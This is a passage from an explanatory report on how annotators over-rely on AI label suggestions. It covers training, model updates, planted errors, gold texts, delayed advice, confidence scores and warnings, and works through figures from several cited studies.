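People can become more accurate just by agreeing with a good model more often. The simpler of the two models in the study was right on 86% of reviews. Someone who agrees with it on a random 65% of reviews will get about 61% right (0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.14). If they agree on a random 80%, they will get about 72% right, a gain of 11 points, even though they accept more wrong verdicts. An annotation tutorial could produce the same kind of gain whenever the software is more accurate than the annotators, so the evaluator has to report how often annotators accept correct suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones.

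Before the main experiments, the researchers interviewed 16 engineering students and found another limit. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why particular words pointed to one label or the other, and seven of them mainly memorised words or matched patterns. Someone who has only memorised "Chicago" won't know how to interpret it in a review of a New York hotel. Similarly, an annotator who has memorised that "dc" means stopping a drug will mislabel it where it refers to a patient going home.

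In the first experiment, 74% of trainees called the training useful. The figure was 90% in the group that had both guidelines and examples, but its members did not score significantly higher than the other trainees.

### General lessons about AI

Many projects can share a general lesson, which saves writing a tutorial for each task. He et al. summarise two experiments by Chiang and Yin that tested such lessons. In one, teaching people about machine learning reduced over-reliance among those who did well at the task but did not change how much weaker participants relied on the model. In the other, a short session explained that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data. This reduced over-reliance on the model for such data.

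The first result makes sense because doubt is useful mainly to people who can find a better answer. The second experiment's lesson was more specific than a general warning because it told people when to be careful. An equivalent lesson for annotators would explain that the software learned from one hospital's notes and may misread another hospital's abbreviations.

Telling people that software makes mistakes seems unlikely to be enough. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had heard this and still missed most of the errors that the software failed to flag. But they all got the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

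In a workshop by Clerc and colleagues, pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school learned how chatbots generate text and why they can be wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out important information. Pupils could spot the omissions by comparing the prompt with the problem on their sheet, much as an annotator can compare a suggested label with the text.

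| | With the workshop | Without the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop group accepted fewer prompts of both kinds, but the drop was larger for the incomplete ones. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it. This suggests the pupils became somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart, not just more suspicious. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.228).

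The rise in follow-up questions is more convincing because asking one takes extra effort, like searching for a label when none of the recommended ones fits. The workshop group asked them about twice as often. These pupils also gave more weight to the prompt's quality when judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final answers scored modestly higher.

The researchers could not assign pupils at random. Whole classes went into one group or the other depending on the timetable, which left 76 pupils with the workshop and 40 without. Another 27 who had attended the workshop missed the test. Some of the effect could come from differences between the classes. Some could also come from two extra hours of thinking about chatbots, because the control group had no lesson in place of the workshop. The workshop pupils had also practised checking answers, so the results don't support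 a lecture on AI without practice.

### General lessons or practice with feedback

General lessons had better results than practice with feedback, but other differences between the studies may explain this. Chiang and Yin's lessons reduced over-reliance, while neither Delft experiment found a clear benefit. The successful lessons either told people when to be careful or, in the French school, gave them a lot of practice. The Delft training was very short, and each test contained too few wrong answers to detect a modest effect. In the IntegrAI experiment with traffic lights, practice and feedback without written rules raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 7.1, so this could be a useful gain or nothing.

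A general lesson can teach annotators why fluent or familiar-looking output may be wrong, but only examples from the program they use can teach them its particular errors, such as often marking only half of a compound term. It therefore makes sense to start with a few minutes of general explanation and spend most of the time on practice, although none of these trials compared that combination with either part alone.

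### Why the results differ

Two of the teams each varied a single feature of the training. One changed the order of the debugging reviews, and the other changed how it chose examples of fake reviews. Neither change made a significant difference. Other explanations have to come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways.

Task difficulty is the most plausible explanation for why training helped in some cases and not others. Lessons helped people detect traffic lights, where people working alone were about as accurate as the AI. They didn't help with the multiple-choice questions, where people working alone did much worse than the AI. In the logic experiment, people's first answers were right 41% of the time and the AI's 67%, and again there was no clear benefit. Chiang and Yin's literacy lesson changed reliance on the AI only among the stronger participants. Across these cases, training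 helped where people had a good chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

If that is the reason, tutorials are more promising for experts who label text in their own field than these null results suggest. Even without pre-annotations, the clinicians correctly labelled most of the concepts that the software got right. Crowdworkers who don't know the labelling rules would probably gain more from learning them first than from learning to doubt the software.

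It may also matter whether the feedback is about the person or the AI. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes both Delft experiments, concludes that misjudging the AI's ability can cause over-reliance and that misjudging one's own can cause under-reliance. The logic tutorial mainly corrected people's view of themselves, and the debugging exercise mainly corrected their view of the AI. He and colleagues recommend covering the strengths and weaknesses of both. Annotation feedback can do this in a single message, such as "The software was right about 'TNBC', and you changed it." This idea is reasonable but untested, because neither experiment gave any group both kinds of feedback.

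The number of examples doesn't explain much. People saw four in the logic tutorial, eight in the debugging exercise and ten in the training on fake reviews, and only the last group clearly improved. The proportion of failures may matter more. In both Delft experiments, the AI was wrong on half of the practice items, more often than in the work that followed. If trainees took the practice items as typical, they had good reason to become too suspicious. Neither experiment included a group that practised at the AI's real accuracy, so this remains a guess, but it is still a reason to end a tutorial with a block of suggestions that are right about as often as in real work.

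Incentives don't explain the differences either. The logic, debugging and fake-review experiments all paid a small bonus for each correct answer, and only the fake-review experiment found a benefit. None of them tested what happens when careful checking costs people money, as it does for annotators who earn a fixed amount per document. The logic experiment also made participants wait 30 seconds before they could submit their first answer, whereas some of the clinicians accepted pre-annotations in less than a second. A tutorial that works when everyone has to slow down may help less when people can accept suggestions immediately.

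### What carries over to annotation

The results apply best to label recommendation. In both Delft experiments, people made their own decision before they saw advice. Annotators who get recommended labels also start from their own reading of the text, at least when they choose the span. With pre-annotation, the answer is already on the screen, so annotators have to notice a problem before they think about alternatives. Training that makes people defend their first answer may not help these annotators if they never formed one.

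The trials also provide very little evidence about omissions. Participants got a verdict, an answer or a prompt for every item and decided what to do with it. They never had to search a page for something the software had overlooked. The pupils who asked follow-up questions came closest, because they had to notice that something was missing from the chatbot's answer. But they had the poor answer in front of them, whereas nothing distinguishes an unmarked "RV thrombus" from the surrounding text.

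The effects may not last, either. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and the Delft experiments and the fake-review trials tested people in the same session. But an annotation project can run for months, and annotators may handle more suggestions in their first hour than most of these participants saw in the whole experiment.

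## Keeping reliance accurate after the tutorial

A tutorial teaches annotators about one version of the software and one kind of text. If the team updates the software or adds documents from a new source, the lesson can become wrong. Even if it stays right, annotators may stop applying it when they get tired. Retraining helps when the lesson is outdated, but tired annotators need checks while they work.

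### When a better model makes the lesson wrong

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it fits the experience people already have with the system. A new version can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes in cases where people have learned to rely on the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found standard training methods did not produce compatible updates.

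Suppose the software gets 850 of 1,000 labels right and the tutorial covers every type of error among the other 150. Annotators catch 80% of the types of error they were taught about and 40% of other types, so they accept 30 wrong labels (150 × 0.2). An update then fixes 90 of the old errors and introduces 40 of a new type. The software now gets 900 labels right, but annotators accept 36 wrong ones: 12 of the 60 remaining old errors (60 × 0.2) and 24 of the 40 new ones (40 × 0.6). The finished data may still be slightly better, because fewer labels need correcting. But annotators miss most of the new errors and waste time rechecking the 90 labels the update fixed.

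Bansal and colleagues propose penalising new errors when retraining the model. The follow-up *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that making an update more compatible with the previous model generally makes it less accurate. Only a team that trains its own model can make this trade-off, so a team that uses a vendor's model has to retrain its annotators instead.

### When to retrain annotators, and with which items

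The builder can find out what an update changed by running the old and new versions on the same gold texts, which takes no annotator time. This is worth doing even after a small prompt change, which can affect many labels.

| Old version | New version | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Several examples of each type, as the main lesson |
| Wrong | Right | A few examples, so that annotators stop doubting these labels |
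| Wrong | Wrong | One or two reminders |
| Right | Right | Enough to end with a block at the new accuracy |

The same comparison works for omissions. Types of concept that the old version marked but the new one misses deserve the most attention, because annotators are not used to looking for them. If the new errors form no describable group, a short notice with the new accuracy is probably enough.

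A change in the labelling rules can alter both the correct labels and the model's suggestions. The *WhoSaidIt* project, at the language-learning company Duolingo, uses one document both as the annotators' guideline and as the basis for the model's prompts. Under its revised rules, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. Old and new labels for the speaker's gender agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly more than by chance in English and Chinese (below 0.1). The sample over-represented texts on which the model and the original annotators disagreed, so the change in ordinary work would be smaller. Still, the English annotators had far more to relearn than the Japanese ones, and a project could retrain the groups separately.

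The software's accuracy is harder to check on new documents, because the old gold texts don't show how it handles them. Experts need to annotate a sample first. With 200 suggestions and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop to 75% would be noticeable but a drop to 82% would not. Annotators' rejection rate is easy to monitor, but it can rise because the suggestions have got worse or because annotators have become more suspicious.

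### Planted errors with an alert

Levy and colleagues proposed, but did not test, planting wrong suggestions in real work to keep annotators alert. If an annotator accepts one, the platform immediately notifies them and restores the original suggestion.

There is little direct evidence that planted errors keep reliance accurate after the tutorial. *Adjust for Trust* cites work by Swaroop and colleagues that used probe questions to estimate how likely a person is to over-rely, but this doesn't show that such questions reduce over-reliance. The argument for planted errors is that they give annotators feedback on mistakes they would otherwise never hear about.

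They also measure an individual's acceptance rate, though this takes more of them than a builder might expect. For a 95% margin of error of *d*, the number needed is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator accepts. For someone who accepts 20%, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | 16 |
| ±15 points | 28 |
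| ±10 points | 62 |
| ±5 points | 246 |

The formula is rough for the smallest samples. If an annotator handles 1,000 suggestions a day and one in 100 is planted, reaching 62 planted suggestions takes just over six days. At 15 seconds each, including any alert, they take about 15 minutes in total.

Spotting an annotator with a serious problem takes fewer planted errors. If the platform flagged anyone who accepted at least four out of ten, it would have a 93% chance of flagging an annotator who accepts 58% of wrong labels, as the worst of the clinicians did, and a 7% chance of flagging one who accepts 17%, the clinicians' median.

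Planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, since an absurd label only tests whether the annotator is paying attention. Like a tutorial with many failures, they can also make annotators too suspicious. If the software is wrong on 3% of suggestions, planting two more errors per 100 raises the error rate annotators see to about 5%. Alerts that appear only after an annotator accepts a wrong suggestion also make annotators more suspicious.

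The platform can also test for omissions by deleting a correct pre-annotation and checking whether the annotator marks the span. But the concepts that software finds are often easy ones, so this test may overestimate how well annotators catch omissions.

### Gold texts in the queue

A gold text that looks like any other job measures everything at once using the software's real suggestions, but it requires many more of them. If 15% of suggestions are wrong, an annotator has to handle about 413 to encounter 62 wrong ones. At five seconds each, that takes about 35 minutes, plus the experts' time for the gold answers.

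However, the same gold texts also contain about 350 correct suggestions, enough to measure precisely how often annotators wrongly reject them. If the software covers 76% of the concepts, as in the clinical study, the texts also contain about 130 concepts that it missed. Planted errors take less work when the aim is to monitor one known weakness, but gold texts are better for detecting whether annotators have developed others.

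Projects can also check finished work. In *WhoSaidIt*, a senior expert audited annotations at random and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. Reviewing disagreements made sense there because annotators decided before seeing the model's output. When annotators see suggestions first, an accepted error looks like agreement, and only the random audits can catch it.

### Suggestions after a first judgement

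The *WhoSaidIt* annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's output, but the team did not compare this with showing the output from the start. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of delayed advice, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked online participants whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

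In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the rest, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves. When people had to ask, they did slightly worse if the AI was right and somewhat better if it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant. People usually followed the advice they requested, so having to ask did not protect them from the AI's mistakes once they saw its verdict.

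In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people use correct advice less. Participants were reluctant to switch, keeping a wrong answer against correct advice in 41% of cases and a correct answer against wrong advice in 84%. But the final errors, calculated here from the paper's percentages, suggest a different conclusion.

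| Share of answers that were wrong | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Advice shown with the photographs | 6.0% | 28.3% |
| Advice shown only after a disagreement | 4.3% | 37.6% |

With delayed advice, people made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. The design helps explain this, since only people who disagreed with the AI got a second look, so anyone who changed their mind moved towards its answer. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. Even so, they are a reason to avoid showing suggestions only when they contradict the annotator, because that can't catch a mistake the annotator and the software both make.

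Delay also gives up much of the time that suggestions save, especially with pre-annotation.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 suggestions marked "90%" are correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles with AI advice, using both calibrated and miscalibrated scores. Accuracy rose by 20% with calibrated scores (95% confidence interval 18 to 23%) and by only 2% with miscalibrated ones (0 to 4%). People tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject correct advice.

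A bad score can therefore cause both kinds of mistake. Before showing scores, a builder should group a few hundred suggestions by score and check each group against the gold answers. With 100 suggestions marked "90%", the standard error of the measured accuracy is three percentage points, which is small enough to reveal serious overconfidence. The builder should repeat the check after every update.

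People may use a confidence score badly even when it is well calibrated. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers had a reasonably accurate score and still followed wrong verdicts, and the clinicians mostly ignored their confidence flags. In a third face-matching experiment, a similarity percentage helped people no more than the plain verdict did. Scores probably work best when they are easy to read and the annotator can act on a low one.

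### Warnings, pauses and explanations

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting advice from the language model GPT-4o to 400 online participants. The first added a disclaimer asking people to verify the information, the second highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer. Participants answered before seeing the advice, which was right half the time on the logic questions. The table covers only logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The d-prime values are calculated from the two rates.

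| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it added almost no time. But each person answered just two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve this balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. An annotator who sees it next to every suggestion could stop reading it within an hour. Leaving the answer out of the advice nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the bean task, which makes this approach too slow for most annotation.

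*Adjust for Trust* tested help that appears only when a person seems likely to need it. Participants answered 30 science questions or medical cases with AI advice, learned the right answer each time and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers then showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8.

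In a trial with a real language model and 30 people per group, this reduced how often people accepted wrong answers when their trust was high, from 56% to 42%, and how often they rejected right answers when their trust was low, from 65% to 44%. Showing explanations all the time worked less well. A ten-second pause before the final decision, without any explanation, also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

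These effects are large, but the comparisons cover only moments of high or low trust. The help itself can change how much people trust the AI, so the people who reach those moments may differ between groups. The method also requires a trust rating and the right answer after every decision, and real annotation provides neither. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their F1 scores were only 0.5 or lower.

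A platform could add pauses for annotators who have just accepted several planted errors. This is untested, but the added time is easy to control. A ten-second pause on each of 1,000 daily suggestions would take almost three hours, while pausing on only the 50 riskiest would take about eight minutes.

### Finding what the software missed

Most of these measures act on a suggestion, so they do nothing for a concept without one. Someone has to search the text again.

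Suppose a note has 100 concepts and the software marks 76. At the clinicians' median rate, an annotator with pre-annotations finds 14 of the other 24 and misses 10. A second annotator who works without suggestions and finds 74% of concepts would recover about seven of those 10. This estimate is optimistic, because concepts that one person misses tend to be hard for others too. When two annotators prepared the clinical gold standard, the second added only about 15% more spans, some of which were probably wrong.

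A full second annotation roughly doubles the work. To reduce the work, the second person can annotate only a sample of texts, or only the types of concept that the software often misses. The first annotator could instead make a second pass with the boxes hidden, but they may remember which parts looked finished. None of the studies described here compares the two approaches.

Another option is for annotators to mark the text unaided first, after which the platform shows only the suggestions for text they left unmarked. People also miss a lot when they work alone. In *WhoSaidIt*, the original annotators' labels were nearly always right, but they often found only about half of the cases they should have labelled. The sample was deliberately difficult and the rules had changed since the original annotation, so ordinary recall was probably higher. Late suggestions can recover some of the missed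 cases without distracting annotators during their first search.

### Choosing between a tutorial, a new interface and no suggestions

The table compares the options by the mistake they address. Apart from the tutorial, most of the evidence comes from tasks other than annotation.

| Measure | Wrong label accepted | Right label rejected | Item omitted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | Helps with errors it covers, on mixed evidence | Helps if it includes right suggestions that look doubtful | Can reveal the problem | Perhaps half an hour, and again after major changes |
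| Planted errors with alerts | Plausible but untested | May get worse | Only if the platform also deletes suggestions | About 15 minutes per 62 errors |
| Gold texts | Measures it | Measures it | Measures it | About 35 minutes for 62 wrong suggestions, plus expert time |
| Suggestions after a first judgement | Mixed results | Mixed results | Helps if people search the whole text first | Much of the time suggestions save |
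| Calibrated scores | Can help | Can help | No effect | Very little |
| Pauses or explanations | Can help | Explanations can help | No effect | 10 to 15 seconds each |
| Second annotator without suggestions | Catches some | Catches some | Helps most | Up to double |

A tutorial is enough when the software fails in a few recognisable ways, annotators know the subject well enough to correct it, and gold texts show that they still do so weeks later. The project should also be one where an occasional omission does little harm.

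The interface needs changing when annotators know the lesson but don't apply it. If they accept labels in under a second, a pause on the riskiest types is more likely to help than another round of practice. If they overlook unmarked concepts, the team can switch from pre-annotation to label recommendation, where annotators find the spans themselves.

Withholding suggestions makes sense where they lower accuracy, and a pilot can show where that is. Take the untrained annotators from the comparison of tutorials X and Y, who accept 95% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones and correctly relabel 80% of the rest. Suppose they also get 80% of labels right alone. If the software is right on a share *a* of items, their final accuracy is:

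0.99a + 0.48(1 − a)

Annotators' accuracy with suggestions falls below the 80% they achieve without them when the software is right less than about 63% of the time. Tutorial Y halves the acceptance of wrong suggestions, which raises accuracy on items with wrong suggestions from 48% to 64% and lowers the threshold to about 46%. For ambiguous abbreviations, which the software gets right half the time, the team should therefore hide suggestions from untrained annotators (73.5% accuracy with suggestions) but can show them to trained ones (81.5%). It should hide them from everyone if it will use the labels to evaluate the same software.
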